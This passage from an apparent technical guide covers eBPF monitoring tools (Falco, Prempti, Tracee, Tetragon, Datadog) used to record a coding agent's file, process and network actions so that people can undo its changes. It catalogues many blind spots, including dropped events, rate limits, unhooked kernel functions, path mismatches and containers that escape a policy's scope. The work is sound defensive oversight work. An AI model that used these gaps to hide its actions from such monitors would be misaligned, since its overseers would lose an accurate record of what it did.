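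Version 0.42 also added an option to save the system calls themselves. A rule can start a capture when it fires, and Falco then writes the events to a file for later analysis. According to Sysdig, the capture begins when Falco detects the suspicious behaviour, which suits an investigator who wants to know what an intruder did next. If the trigger is the deletion of a database, though, the capture will lack the events that led up to it.

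For an agent, it is better to start the capture when the agent launches and let it run for the whole session. The file can contain only calls that the driver collected, so by default it has no `write` events. Since version 0.44, an administrator can also cap the size of capture files. Falco notes in its own log when it cuts a file short, but the file omits all later operations.

### How Falco reports dropped events

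Falco normally gives each CPU its own buffer, which was 8 megabytes in Kilby and colleagues' example. The modern probe can also share a buffer among several CPUs. The driver counts the events it has to discard, and Falco checks these counts every second. The operator chooses under `syscall_event_drops` whether Falco responds to a loss by ignoring it, logging a critical message, sending an alert, or exiting.

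The standard configuration file also sets a threshold of 10% for lost events. Falco takes no action if it loses a smaller share in a given second, so an operator who wants to use the record for repairs should lower the threshold to zero.

The message gives the number of events Falco lost in the last second, but not the files or processes involved. Falco's optional metrics group the losses into rough categories, including process creation, program launches, opens and closes. An operator can tell from these whether lineage or file paths are likely to have been affected.

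Making Falco exit helps little here, because the agent keeps running with no record at all. Sending the alert to the program that runs the agent would be more useful, since that program could pause the agent while someone compares the project with a backup. Even then, the agent may have been making changes for up to a second before Falco checks its counters.

Falco's guide to dropped events gives figures reported by users and advises treating them with caution. Falco usually has no trouble below about 1,000 events per second per CPU but may fall behind above 3,000. The guide suggests accepting a loss of 1–2% of events on the busiest servers. That may be tolerable for detecting attacks, since an intruder often does several things that match a rule. At that rate, an agent session with 20,000 events would lose 200 to 400, and any of them could be the open call that supplied a path or the only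 record of a deletion. The losses would also tend to occur during bursts of activity, such as a large build, when the agent is changing the most files. Researchers have measured such losses under load for sysdig, a tool that shares Falco's capture libraries.

Falco's driver cannot easily reduce the load by keeping only the agent's events. It filters by system call, and the guide notes that in the kernel it has only the raw arguments, which are hard to connect with other events. The agent's events therefore compete for buffer space with events from every other program on the machine.

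### Prempti: Falco rules for an agent's tool calls

In May 2026, the Falco team introduced Prempti, an experimental program that applies Falco rules to a coding agent's tool calls, which are its structured requests to run commands or to read or edit files. A hook fires before the agent carries out each call and passes it to Falco's rule engine through a local socket (Grasso, *Introducing Prempti*). The rules allow the call, deny it or ask the user. A monitor mode only logs the calls. Prempti needs neither root access nor a kernel driver and runs on Linux, macOS and Windows. At launch it supported only Claude Code.

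The events have their own fields, such as `tool.name`, `tool.input_command`, `tool.file_path` and `agent.cwd` (the agent's working directory). Grasso's sample rule denies commands that pipe text into a shell, which it recognises by searching for strings such as `| sh`. This also matches `| sha256sum`, so the rule would stop an agent from checking a download against its checksum. It would also miss a pipe inside a script that the agent runs by name. A longer version in CNCF's announcement catches pipes without a space but still searches for `| sh`.

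Grasso acknowledges that if an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti records `gcc main.c -o main` and `./main`, but not the system calls the program makes.

Suppose `./main` overwrites `scores.csv`, deletes `cache.db` and connects to a server. Falco's kernel driver is also running, with rules that report all such calls by the agent's descendants. The two records of `./main` would contain:

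| | Prempti | Falco with a kernel driver |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | command and the agent's working directory | command, process ID, user and ancestors |
| `scores.csv` | nothing | path and flags of the open, but no writes by default |
| `cache.db` | nothing | path and result of the deletion |
| Server | nothing | address and port |
| Link to the agent | the agent's own request | ancestors, if the process table is complete |
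| Outcome | none, because the event comes before the command runs | return value of each recorded call |

Prempti's record of the compile command is easier to use than Falco's because its one line shows that the agent built `main` from `main.c`. Falco reports the compiler, assembler and linker launches separately, along with temporary files that `gcc` removes before it finishes. Someone undoing the command has to pick out the one file that remains.

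Prempti's timing is also better for preserving prior state. The agent waits for a decision before it runs `./main`, so `scores.csv` is still intact, whereas Falco reports the open after the kernel has emptied the file. Prempti does not make copies, and the text `./main` does not show which files to copy. A separate tool could snapshot the whole project directory during this pause. `scores.csv` and `cache.db` could then be restored, but not files elsewhere on the machine or anything the program changed on the server.

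## Tracee: security events and copies of written files

Tracee can report that a program wrote data and also save a copy of that data. Aqua Security develops it as an open-source tool for investigating attacks, in which an analyst may need to examine a malicious program that the attacker has since deleted. Someone undoing an agent's session, however, usually wants copies of the files as they were before the agent changed them.

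Aqua Security's *Docs* for version 0.24 describes Tracee's recent move to a new architecture and new commands. Socket's package index page, *github.com/aquasecurity/tracee* (2025), dates version 0.23.2 to July 2025. Commands from older tutorials may no longer work. For example, the option that saves written files was `--capture write` in Aqua Security's *tracee --capture* and is now `--artifacts file-write`.

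### Event families

Aqua Security's *Events* lists six types of built-in event: system calls, network, security, LSM, containers and miscellaneous. Tracee can report more than 400 system calls, with their arguments and return values. Its LSM events come from the kernel's `security_` functions, and most have the same names as those functions, such as `security_file_open`. These events describe the file the kernel found, so another thread can't falsify the record by swapping the filename.

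Tracee's network events range from single packets to decoded DNS and HTTP messages. The `net_tcp_connect` event, which Aqua Security added in version 0.20, reports new connections and can use DNS data to name the server. The HTTP events are less useful for an agent's requests to outside services, because nearly all of those requests are encrypted with HTTPS.

Tracee derives some events, such as `file_modification`, from several observations. This event helps with a problem in Falco's record, where a file opened for writing looks the same whether or not the program then changed it. According to Aqua Security's *file modification*, Tracee checks whether a file's change time (ctime) changes between opening and closing. If it does, Tracee sends one event for that opening, however many writes there were. A `SELECT` query that opens an SQLite database for writing but doesn't change it should therefore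 produce no event. A changed ctime doesn't prove that the contents changed, since `chmod` updates it too. The kernel also updates ctime after a write through a shared memory mapping, so this event may catch some changes that never appear as `write` calls.

Tracee reports detections, which are records of behaviour that matches a known threat, in the same stream as ordinary events. DefectDojo, a system for managing security findings, gives the two different titles so that nobody mistakes an ordinary file deletion for an attack. An agent's deletion of the wrong directory probably matches no known threat, so a person undoing the agent's work needs the ordinary events.

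### The fields of a file event and a process event

Aqua Security's *Getting Started with Forensics* includes the output for two commands typed into bash. The first, `echo write testing 123 > /tmp/testing.txt`, produced the file event below. The second, `/bin/ls`, made bash create a child process. These are the main fields:

| Field | `security_file_open` | `clone` |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 1657321167356748797 | 1657322300531713371 |
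| `processName` | bash | bash |
| `processId` | 2578238 | 2578238 |
| `parentProcessId` | 2578237 | 2578237 |
| `userId` | 1000 | 1000 |
| `mountNamespace` | 4026531840 | 4026531840 |
| `pidNamespace` | 4026531836 | 4026531836 |
| `containerId` | empty | empty |
| `returnValue` | 0 | 3331757 |
| `pathname` | /tmp/testing.txt | |
| `dev` | 271581185 | |
| `inode` | 1966101 | |
| `ctime` | 1657321027326584850 | |

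Times are in nanoseconds since 1970. The two namespace numbers identify bash's view of the filesystem and of process IDs; a container normally has its own view of each. The container field is empty because bash was running directly on the host. Each event also has a `hostProcessId`, which differs from `processId` inside a container and can be used to match Tracee's record with one from another tool.

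The return value of `clone` is the process ID of the new child, so the event ties process 3331757 to bash. It doesn't show that the child then ran `ls`. Tracee records that in a separate event, `sched_process_exec`, which fires when a process starts running a new program.

The zero in the LSM file event doesn't show that the open succeeded. Tracee reported the result in a separate event for the `openat` call, which returned 3, the new file descriptor. Only the LSM event has the inode number, so a useful record needs both events. The `openat` event appears second in the output although its timestamp is 19 microseconds earlier, apparently because Tracee records the time when the call starts and sends the event when it returns.

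The `ctime` field also indicates whether the file existed before the event. The ctime of `/tmp/testing.txt` was 140 seconds before the event, so the file was already there and bash truncated it. A new file would have a ctime within a few milliseconds of the event.

### Why inode numbers survive a rename

On Linux, a filename is a directory entry that points to an inode, the filesystem's record of a file. Renaming a file changes the directory entry but not the inode number. If an agent renames `config.yml` to `config.bak` and then writes a new `config.yml`, a record of paths alone appears to show that one file, `config.yml`, changed twice. A record that includes inode numbers might show that inode 5120 is now `config.bak` and the new `config.yml` is inode 5177. The record also needs the device number, because two filesystems can each have an inode 5120.

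Tracee's rename event, *security_inode_rename*, lists only the old path and the new one, not the inode number. A program reading the record has to find that number in an earlier event for the old path or a later one for the new path. The event also has no field to show whether the rename destroyed a file that already existed at the new path.

Some ordinary edits give a path a new inode. `sed -i` writes a temporary file and renames it over the original, though it appears to edit the file in place. `mv` between two filesystems copies the data to a new file and deletes the old one. The kernel can also reuse a deleted file's inode number for a new file. A repair script should keep both the path and the inode number, and use event times to distinguish successive files with the same number.

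### A policy that follows one agent

A Tracee policy has a scope, which selects processes, and rules, which select events. The following policy covers an agent whose process ID is 4098 and whose project is in `/home/dev/shop`:

```yaml
apiVersion: tracee.aquasec.com/v1beta1
kind: Policy
metadata:
  name: coding-agent
  annotations:
    description: changes made during one agent session
spec:
  scope:
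    - tree=4098
  rules:
    - event: sched_process_exec
    - event: security_file_open
      filters:
        - data.pathname=/home/dev/shop/*
    - event: file_modification
    - event: security_inode_rename
    - event: security_inode_unlink
    - event: net_tcp_connect
```

The `tree` setting selects events that descend from a given process, and the filter on `security_file_open` excludes files outside the project. Aqua Security's *Rules* also describes filters on return values. A rule for the `unlinkat` system call with the filter `retval=0` would exclude failed deletions. A fuller record also needs rules for new directories, links, permission changes and truncation.

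Tracee needs the process ID before the agent starts, or it will miss the agent's first commands. A developer can open a new shell, print its ID with `echo $$`, put it in the policy, start Tracee from another terminal, and then launch the agent from the first shell.

Aqua Security's *Scopes* lists other ways to select the agent. `executable` selects a program by its path, and adding `follow` includes its descendants. This filter works across sessions without needing a process ID, but it can't isolate an agent such as Gemini CLI, which shares the Node.js program with other software. `uid` selects a user, so it includes the owner's work if the owner and agent share an account. It can also miss commands the agent runs with `sudo`, which have user ID 0. An agent in its own container is easier to separate, because `container` can select it by container ID.

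The policy above can miss changes made in a container that the agent starts. The `docker` command has a background service create the container, so the processes inside it descend from that service rather than the agent. If the agent runs `docker run` with the project directory mounted, and a script in the container deletes project files, the policy won't record the deletions. A second policy with the scope `container=new` would record them, but someone would have to match the container to the agent's `docker` command.

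### What Tracee can save

With the `--artifacts` option, Tracee saves the data that programs write or read, the binaries they execute, and network packets. It can also save kernel modules, eBPF bytecode, and regions of memory that change from writable to executable, which are mainly useful for analysing malware. Tracee stores all of this in a subdirectory of `/tmp/tracee` unless the operator chooses another location. Many systems clear `/tmp` when they restart, and an agent's cleanup command might clear it sooner.

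This command saves what the agent's processes write to the project:

```
sudo tracee --output json --scope tree=4098 \
  --artifacts dir.path=/var/lib/tracee \
  --artifacts 'file-write.filters=path=/home/dev/shop/*'
```

Tracee allows up to three path filters, each a prefix of up to 50 characters, according to Aqua Security's *artifacts*. Other filters select a type of file (regular files, pipes, sockets or ELF binaries) or one of the three standard streams. A file must match one filter of each kind that the operator uses. Operators cannot set a maximum file size.

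Tracee saves one copy of each executed binary, so if an agent compiles `main.c`, runs the program and deletes it, an investigator can still examine what ran. When the agent runs `python3 fix.py`, the executed binary is the Python interpreter. Tracee can save the script only as a written file, and only if the agent wrote it while capture was on.

Tracee's packet capture covers all traffic on the machine, regardless of which events the operator selected, unless the `filtered` option is on. Tracee can split the packets into separate files by process, container or command. It normally saves only the headers, which show where the agent connected but not what it sent. Despite its name, the packet length `default` is not the normal setting. It adds the first 96 bytes of data, while `max` saves everything. If an agent tests a local web server with `curl -X DELETE http://localhost:3000/orders/17`,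 96 bytes are enough to capture the start of the request, including the number of the deleted order. The order's contents were in the server's database, and the packets include them only if the server sends them back.

### How written data reaches the disk

An eBPF program cannot create a file, so Tracee has to send the data to its user-space part, which saves it. Aqua Security's *Uncover Malware Payload Executions Automatically with Tracee* describes the original design, in which Tracee attached a kprobe to `vfs_write`, a kernel function that handles ordinary writes. The eBPF program could read the file's path, device and inode number from the kernel's record of the open file, which is one of the function's arguments. It then copied the data in chunks into a perf buffer.

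Tracee copied the data from each write in chunks of up to 32 kilobytes. The old eBPF limit of 4,096 instructions per program left room for about 100 chunks, or 3 megabytes. The developers raised this to about 100 megabytes by using tail calls, in which one eBPF program passes execution to another. The kernel allowed 32 of these in a row. Programs usually write large files in much smaller pieces, so the total volume of data passing through the buffer is more likely to cause problems than the limit on a single write.

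Tracee names each saved file after its device and inode, as in `write.dev-271581185.inode-1966101`. The name doesn't include the path, so finding the copy of `scores.csv` requires an event that contains the path, device and inode. Under this scheme, two writes to the same file an hour apart go to the same saved file, not separate versions.

Changes made through memory mappings or io_uring don't pass through `vfs_write`. Recent versions of `cp` usually bypass it too, because they use `copy_file_range` to copy the data directly within the kernel. If an agent runs `cp template.env .env`, Tracee may report that `.env` changed without saving its new contents.

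If Tracee loses a chunk because the buffer is full, the saved copy either has a gap or closes it with later data, depending on where Tracee writes the chunks that follow. The copy's filename doesn't show that it is incomplete. If the agent's file still exists, someone can compare the copy with it. If the agent has deleted the file, the best check is to see whether the copy covers every write in the `vfs_write` events, which give each write's position and size, provided Tracee was recording those events too. Tracee's count of lost events is less useful. *Phantom events* describes old benchmarks by NDStrahilevitz in which Tracee missed events that its counter didn't include.

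### New content and prior state

Tracee saves the data written to a file but not the data it replaces, so the saved copy alone can't undo the change. Aqua Security suggests using the feature as "a (very) simple backup service" for a directory. But when an agent runs `echo "DEBUG=1" > .env`, Tracee saves the eight bytes that bash wrote, not the old database password, which bash erased when it opened the file. In Aqua Security's example, the saved file contains "write testing 123" but not what `/tmp/testing.txt` held before the write.

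Deletion and truncation involve no written data, so Tracee has nothing to save. When a program changes part of a file, Tracee saves only the new part. If an agent changes one price in a large SQLite database, SQLite typically writes a 4,096-byte page, and Tracee saves that page with the new price. Events for changes to file attributes also omit the old values. According to Aqua Security's *vfs utimes*, the event for a timestamp change contains the new access and modification times but not the old ones.

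A complete history of writes to a file would contain every earlier version, because each write starts from the content the previous one left. Recovering the password this way would require Tracee to have been running when the developer first wrote `.env`, with a scope that included the developer's editor. Someone would also need to have moved the saved copy elsewhere before the agent's write, because overwriting a file with `>` keeps its inode number and Tracee would put the new data in the same saved file. For most projects, an ordinary backup is much simpler.

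Tracee's `file-read` capture, which saves the data that programs read, can preserve more of the prior state. `sed -i` reads the whole original before replacing it, and many agents read a file before they edit it, so the old contents would be among the saved data. But `echo` with `>` and `rm` do not read the file they overwrite or delete. The volume of saved data can also be very large, since a compiler may read thousands of header files to build one program.

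### When copies of the new content help

The copies are most useful for a file that the agent created and later deleted. For example, an agent might write a migration script, run it against a database, and then delete it. All the script's contents passed through `vfs_write`, so Tracee can save the whole file, and the script shows what has to be reversed in the database. It is best to move the saved copy elsewhere soon after the deletion. On ext4, a common Linux filesystem, the next new file can immediately receive the same inode number, and Tracee would then write that file's data into the same copy.

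The copies can also help a developer reapply good changes. Suppose an agent made 40 good edits before a bad command damaged files across the project. Restoring last night's backup repairs the damage but also removes the edits. If Tracee saved the edited files and the bad command didn't overwrite the copies, the developer can then put the good versions back.

A third use is to separate the agent's changes from later ones. If a developer has worked on `config.yml` since the agent edited it, restoring the backup would discard the developer's work. A three-way merge tool can remove the agent's changes and keep the developer's if the two sets don't overlap. It needs the file as it was before the agent's edit, as the agent left it and as it is now. Tracee can supply the agent's version, which might otherwise no longer exist. The earlier version still has to come from a backup, a Git commit or a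 tool that copies files before they change.

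## Tetragon: process records and policies applied in the kernel

Falco's driver sends events from every program on the machine to user space for filtering. Tetragon can do much of that filtering in the kernel. An administrator writes a policy that names a kernel function and the paths or programs of interest, and Tetragon's eBPF programs discard other events before they enter the buffer. Tetragon is part of Cilium, a networking project for Kubernetes, which runs containers, but it also works on Linux machines without Kubernetes.

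### What Tetragon records without a policy

By default, Tetragon reports when programs start and exit, according to Tetragon's *Process lifecycle*. A start event includes the program's path, arguments, working directory, user, start time and parent, as well as its container and pod if it has them. If an agent runs `python3 fix.py`, the default record shows that the script ran but not which files it changed.

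The exit event adds the exit code or the signal that ended the process, which can show whether there is anything to undo. In an example from Tetragon's *Concepts*, `curl` exits with code 60, which means it could not verify the server's certificate. It stopped before sending its request, so nothing changed on the server.

Each start event also has an execution identifier, `exec_id`. It is a base64 encoding of the machine's name, the program's start time in nanoseconds since boot, and the process ID. Another example in the same documentation shows why the process ID is not enough. Someone asked bash to run a single `curl` command, and bash replaced itself with `curl` instead of creating a child:

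| Field | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| `binary` | /bin/bash | /usr/bin/curl |
| `pid` | 52699 | 52699 |
| Start time in `exec_id` | 13548670883299 | 13548674321373 |
| `uid` | 0 | 0 |
| `cwd` | / | / |
| Pod | default/xwing | default/xwing |

The two programs share a process ID, but their start times differ by 3.4 milliseconds, so each has its own `exec_id`. The kernel also reuses the IDs of finished processes. Many systems allow only 32,768 process IDs at a time, and a few large builds can use them all. Someone who grouped a long session's events by process ID could then attribute a developer's edit to an agent's command that had finished an hour earlier.

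The field `parent_exec_id` links each program to the one that started it. Tetragon records this link when the program starts, so a reader can still trace a development server to the agent after the shell that launched it has exited. Each event normally describes only the process and its parent, so the reader has to follow the identifiers through earlier start events to reach the agent. The `--enable-ancestors` option adds the whole chain to each event, so losing one start event does less damage.

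Tetragon's default log settings can remove much of this record. The defaults listed in Tetragon's *Reference* for Helm, the usual installer on Kubernetes, exclude every process outside a pod from the log. An agent that runs directly on the machine therefore leaves no entries in the log, although Tetragon's live event stream still includes it. Tetragon also starts a new log file after 10 megabytes and keeps five old ones, for a total of about 60 megabytes, or 30,000 events at 2 kilobytes each. One large package installation with file monitoring on could push the start of the session out of the log.

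### A policy for writes to a project

To record anything else, an administrator loads a TracingPolicy, a YAML file that specifies one or more hooks. A hook can be a kprobe, a tracepoint, an LSM hook or a function in an ordinary program. The following policy records writes to `/home/dev/shop` by an agent and its descendants. It assumes the agent's program is `/usr/local/bin/claude`.

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v1alpha1
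kind: TracingPolicy
metadata:
  name: "agent-writes"
spec:
  kprobes:
  - call: "security_file_permission"
    syscall: false
    return: true
    args:
    - index: 0
      type: "file"
    - index: 1
      type: "int"
    returnArg:
      index: 0
      type: "int"
    selectors:
    - matchBinaries:
      - operator: "In"
        values:
        - "/usr/local/bin/claude"
        followChildren: true
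      matchArgs:
      - index: 0
        operator: "Prefix"
        values:
        - "/home/dev/shop/"
      - index: 1
        operator: "Equal"
        values:
        - "2"
      matchReturnArgs:
      - index: 0
        operator: "Equal"
        values:
        - "0"
```

`args` specifies how Tetragon reads the function's arguments. The first is a pointer to the kernel's structure for an open file, and the type `file` makes Tetragon work out the full path from it. The second is a number, 2 for a write and 4 for a read.

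An event must pass all of the selector's filters. This selector requires the right program, a path inside the project, a write, and a return value of 0 (allowed). The path ends in a slash because `/home/dev/shop` would also match `/home/dev/shop-old`. Other filters can match a user's privileges or a namespace, which is useful for an agent in its own container. A hook can have up to five selectors, and according to Tetragon's *Tracing Policy*, the first one that matches determines what Tetragon does. Tetragon normally sends an event, but it can also block the operation or kill the process.

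Tetragon's *Selectors* lists several limits on `followChildren`. It doesn't match children that existed before the policy was loaded, so the administrator has to load the policy before the agent starts work. It also requires the program's exact path. If each update installs the agent in a new directory, the policy will still load without errors after an update but will record nothing.

### The resulting event

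For `echo "DEBUG=1" > .env`, the event might look like this, with some fields left out:

```json
{
  "process_kprobe": {
    "process": {
      "exec_id": "bGFwdG9wOjgxMjMzMDAwMDAwMDA6NDEyNw==",
      "pid": 4127,
      "uid": 1000,
      "cwd": "/home/dev/shop",
      "binary": "/usr/bin/bash",
      "arguments": "-c \"echo \\\"DEBUG=1\\\" > .env\"",
      "auid": 1000
    },
    "parent": {
      "pid": 4098,
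      "binary": "/usr/local/bin/claude"
    },
    "function_name": "security_file_permission",
    "args": [
      {"file_arg": {
        "path": "/home/dev/shop/.env",
        "permission": "-rw-------"}},
      {"int_arg": 2}
    ],
    "return": {"int_arg": 0},
    "policy_name": "agent-writes"
  },
  "node_name": "laptop",
  "time": "2026-11-03T09:14:07.304498120Z"
}
```

The eBPF programs at the hook supplied the contents of `args`, the return value, the time, and a key that identifies the process. Tetragon's user-space part added the rest. It keeps a cache of processes built from start events, as the package documentation on pkg.go.dev describes. It copied the program's path, arguments, user and working directory from that cache, and added the names of the machine and the policy. On Kubernetes it would also have added the pod's name and labels.

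`cwd` is therefore the directory in which the program started, which may differ from the one it was in when it wrote the file. If the agent had run `cd api && echo "DEBUG=1" > .env` in one shell, `cwd` would still be `/home/dev/shop`, but `args` would contain the correct path, `/home/dev/shop/api/.env`, because Tetragon reads it from the open file.

`auid` is the ID of the user who originally logged in. Unlike `uid`, it stays the same when an agent runs a command with `sudo`, so it can link that command to the account that started it. It is often unset in containers.

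If the start event for a process hasn't arrived, Tetragon holds the write event and looks for the process again, up to 15 times at two-second intervals. An event can appear in the log half a minute late, so a script that reverses changes should sort events by `time`. If the start event was lost, the write event can still give the file's path but may lack the details that link it to the agent.

Unlike Tracee's file events, this event has no inode number, so following a file through a rename is harder. It also doesn't show that bash emptied `.env` before writing to it. Recording that step requires another hook.

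### A policy for outgoing connections

*Exploring Tetragon*, a tutorial from iximiuz Labs, hooks the kernel function `tcp_connect` and uses the `NotDAddr` operator to exclude connections to 127.0.0.1, the machine's own address. That removes harmless traffic from a server's log, but an agent's most damaging request may go to a local service. The exclusion would hide `curl -X DELETE http://localhost:3000/orders/17`, for example. This version keeps local connections and limits the record to the agent:

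```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v1alpha1
kind: TracingPolicy
metadata:
  name: "agent-connections"
spec:
  kprobes:
  - call: "tcp_connect"
    syscall: false
    args:
    - index: 0
      type: "sock"
    selectors:
    - matchBinaries:
      - operator: "In"
        values:
        - "/usr/local/bin/claude"
        followChildren: true
```

For the deletion of order 17, the event has the same process fields as before and an argument like this:

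```json
{"sock_arg": {
  "family": "AF_INET",
  "protocol": "IPPROTO_TCP",
  "saddr": "127.0.0.1",
  "sport": 51422,
  "daddr": "127.0.0.1",
  "dport": 3000,
  "state": "TCP_SYN_SENT"}}
```

The addresses, ports and state come from the kernel. The state `TCP_SYN_SENT` means that `curl` had asked to connect but the server had not yet answered, so the event doesn't show whether the connection succeeded. It doesn't contain the request either. The best evidence of the request is the command line in the process fields, which includes `DELETE` and the order number. If a Python script had sent the request, the command line might show only the script's name.

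A program can also send many requests over one connection, and they all share this event. Connections that don't use TCP produce no event. PostgreSQL's command-line client normally reaches a database on the same machine through a Unix socket, so if an agent runs `psql -f cleanup.sql` there, this policy records nothing. The default start event still includes the name of the SQL file.

An administrator might add hooks deeper in the network code to record when data was sent, but those functions often run while the processor is working for another process. Tetragon's *Hook points* describes a workaround in which Tetragon records which process created each socket and attributes later events on that socket to it. The table of sockets has a fixed size, so if a program opens many connections quickly, Tetragon may discard older entries and name the wrong process. It also attributes a shared socket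 to its creator, even if a child process sent the data. `tcp_connect` avoids these problems because it runs in the process that asked to connect.

### Which kernel functions a policy needs

A policy records only calls to the functions it names. A 2024 version of Tetragon's *Tracing Policy* warned that writing a policy requires knowledge of the Linux kernel and containers. The table lists the main functions for file changes, with an example of what a policy misses if it omits each one.

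| Change | Kernel function | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writes, including through io_uring | `security_file_permission` | `.env` receiving new text |
| Writes through a memory mapping | `security_mmap_file` | a NumPy script changing an array in place |
| Truncation | `security_path_truncate`, `security_file_truncate` | `truncate -s 0 app.log` |
| Rename | `security_path_rename` or `security_inode_rename` | `sed -i` replacing `config.yml` |
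| Deletion | `security_path_unlink` or `security_inode_unlink` | the files that `rm -rf build` removed |
| New files and directories | `security_inode_create`, `security_inode_mkdir` | whether a written file existed before |
| Permissions and owner | `security_path_chmod`, `security_path_chown` | `chmod -R 777 .` |

Tetragon's guide to file monitoring covers only the first three rows. Bombini, another eBPF security tool, also supports hooks for deletion, permissions and ownership.

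Without a rename hook, the record is especially misleading. If an agent runs `sed -i` on `config.yml`, the policy for writes would report only the temporary file, which no longer exists under that name, and no event would mention `config.yml`.

A selector can keep only the memory mappings that are both shared and writable. The `Mask` operator tests individual bits of an argument, so a policy can require the write-access bit in the second argument of `security_mmap_file` and the shared-mapping bit in the third.

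A policy needs two functions to cover truncation because of a change in Linux 6.2. Since then, `security_file_truncate` has checked files that a program already has open, including `.env` when bash empties it. Tetragon warns that `security_path_truncate` may not be available to kprobes on these kernels. If a policy names a function that the running kernel lacks, the whole policy fails to load, so it produces no events for writes either. Tetragon's example policy for file monitoring has this problem. Setting `callNotFound: true` under `ignore` makes Tetragon skip the missing function and load the rest. It does so silently, so a misspelled function name would go unnoticed. The file `/sys/kernel/tracing/available_filter_functions` lists the functions that exist.

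### Paths that do not match

A filter on a project's full path may miss deletions and renames. The hook `security_inode_unlink`, which avoids false reports of refused deletions, identifies a file by its dentry, the kernel's record of a name in a directory. A dentry doesn't show where the filesystem is mounted, so if `/home` is a separate filesystem, Tetragon reports `/home/dev/shop/cache.db` as `/dev/shop/cache.db`. A filter for `/home/dev/shop/` would then discard every deletion in the project.

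`security_path_unlink` also receives the directory's full path, so a policy can filter on that path. Someone who needs to restore files can use this hook and then check which files are actually missing.

A file can also have more than one path. Tetragon produces no event if a program reaches a file through a hard link or bind mount whose path doesn't match the filter. For example, an agent in a container might have the project mounted at `/workspace`, so a filter for the project's path on the host wouldn't match its writes to `/workspace/.env`. Hard links are common in JavaScript projects that use the package manager pnpm, which can link the files in `node_modules` to one central store. If an agent edits one of these files to fix a bug, the change can appear in every other project that uses the package, but the event gives only the path the agent used.

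Prefix filters can also fail on very deep paths. The eBPF program builds a path by starting with the file's name and climbing one directory at a time, and the verifier requires a limit on the number of steps. If Tetragon reaches that limit, the path lacks its first directories, so a prefix filter can't match it.

### Recording data and file hashes

Tetragon can record the data a program writes if a policy hooks the `write` system call and gives its second argument the type `char_buf`. It keeps the first 4,096 bytes of each write, or up to 327,360 bytes with the `maxData` option on Linux 5.4 and later. As with Tracee, the record contains the new content but not what it replaced, and a reader has to find the file's path in another event.

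Some LSM events, such as those from `file_open`, can include a hash of the file's contents. `file_open` runs before the kernel empties the file, so the hash could show which of several backups holds the version of `.env` that the agent overwrote, though it can't restore the file. Tetragon's setup instructions use a kernel setting that hashes programs as they run and files that root opens for reading. Ordinary project files may not get a hash, so an administrator should test this before relying on one.

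### Rate limits and lost events

A policy can limit repeated events with `rateLimit`. If the limit is five minutes, Tetragon sends one event and then suppresses others from the same thread with the same arguments for five minutes. It compares only the first 40 bytes of each argument. The paths of all files in `/home/dev/shop/src/components/checkout/steps/` share their first 40 bytes, so if a script rewrites 30 of these files, the record may show only one. This makes `rateLimit` unsuitable for a record that someone will use to reverse changes.

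Tetragon can also limit the rate of events from a cgroup, a group of processes that the kernel manages together, such as a container. This limit is off by default, according to Tetragon's *Event throttling*. When a cgroup exceeds the limit on a CPU, Tetragon stops sending that cgroup's events until the rate has stayed below the limit for five seconds. It marks the gap with a `THROTTLE_START` and a `THROTTLE_STOP` event, which are 12 seconds apart in the documentation's example. Helm's default log settings leave out both of these events, so the log would not show that anything was missing.

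Other losses happen when a buffer or queue fills up. Tetragon's buffer is about 65 kilobytes per CPU by default, far smaller than the 8 megabytes in the Falco example, although filtering in the kernel means that fewer events need the space. Tetragon counts losses at several stages:

- `tetragon_missed_events_total` counts events that the eBPF programs could not send to user space.
- `tetragon_ringbuf_perf_event_lost_total` counts events lost from the buffer, according to pkg.go.dev.
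- `tetragon_ringbuf_queue_lost_total` counts events lost in the queue behind the buffer, which holds 65,535 by default.
- `tetragon_notify_overflowed_events_total` counts events that a program reading the live stream was too slow to receive.

These names come from 2024 versions and may have changed. Tetragon doesn't publish its metrics until an administrator sets an address for them. Like Falco's counts, the metrics don't identify the files involved. Someone relying on the record can note the values before and after a session, and compare the whole project with a backup if any have risen.

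### Tetragon and coding agents in 2026

Isovalent (2026), the company that created Tetragon, taught a lab on AI agents in its summer school. Participants observed the damage a powerful agent could do, then wrote Tetragon policies to restrict it and checked that the policies worked. In the lab, the record was mainly a way to understand the damage and prevent more of it.

Vaughan (2026), in *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI*, describes a difficulty with applying Tetragon to OpenAI's coding agent. Tetragon's developers designed it for programs such as web servers and databases, whose system calls are fairly predictable, while the files, processes and network destinations a coding agent uses change with every prompt. An administrator can list the few directories a web server should write to, but an agent asked to add a payment form may install a package, start a test database and contact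 a service that nobody anticipated.

This is a greater problem for blocking than for recording, because a policy that blocks unexpected connections will stop some legitimate work, while one that records them only adds events to the log. But the write policy shown above still depends on the prediction that the agent's important changes will be inside `/home/dev/shop`. `git config --global` changes a file in the user's home directory, and `npm install -g` usually writes outside the project too.

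It is safer to follow the agent's processes wherever they write and list only the places to ignore. These selectors could replace the one in the policy for writes:

```yaml
    selectors:
    - matchArgs:
      - index: 0
        operator: "Prefix"
        values:
        - "/home/dev/.cache/"
      matchActions:
      - action: NoPost
    - matchBinaries:
      - operator: "In"
        values:
        - "/usr/local/bin/claude"
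        followChildren: true
      matchArgs:
      - index: 1
        operator: "Equal"
        values:
        - "2"
```

The first selector discards events for the user's cache, which programs can rebuild. The second records every other write by the agent and its descendants. Excluding `/tmp` as well would remove many events for short-lived files, but it would also hide a migration script that an agent wrote there, ran and deleted.

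## Datadog's file monitoring: filtering events in the kernel

Datadog sells monitoring software that customers run on their servers. Its file integrity monitoring watches sensitive files for unauthorised changes and, like Tetragon, filters events in the kernel. Tetragon administrators write the filters by hand, whereas Datadog's software derives them from its detection rules and adds more as it runs. The filtering works well for finding suspicious changes, but it can discard events that someone would need to undo an agent's session.

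### Why Datadog could not send every event

*Scaling real-time file monitoring with eBPF* (Ghigoff, Ribas and colleagues) describes the limits of older methods. A periodic scan of the filesystem misses a file that an attacker changes and restores before the next scan, and it never shows which process made a change. inotify, an older Linux interface for file notifications, doesn't identify the process or container either. The kernel's audit system gives more detail but performs poorly on busy machines. eBPF provided the missing process and container context, but it also produced far more data than Datadog could use.

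Datadog's own servers generated more than 10 billion file events a minute on an ordinary Friday afternoon. Each event was about 5 kilobytes with its context, so sending them all to Datadog's central servers would have required transferring at least 50 terabytes a minute. (The article's estimate of multiple terabytes a second is higher than its figures imply.) Datadog therefore checked events against the rules on each machine and sent on only about one million a minute.

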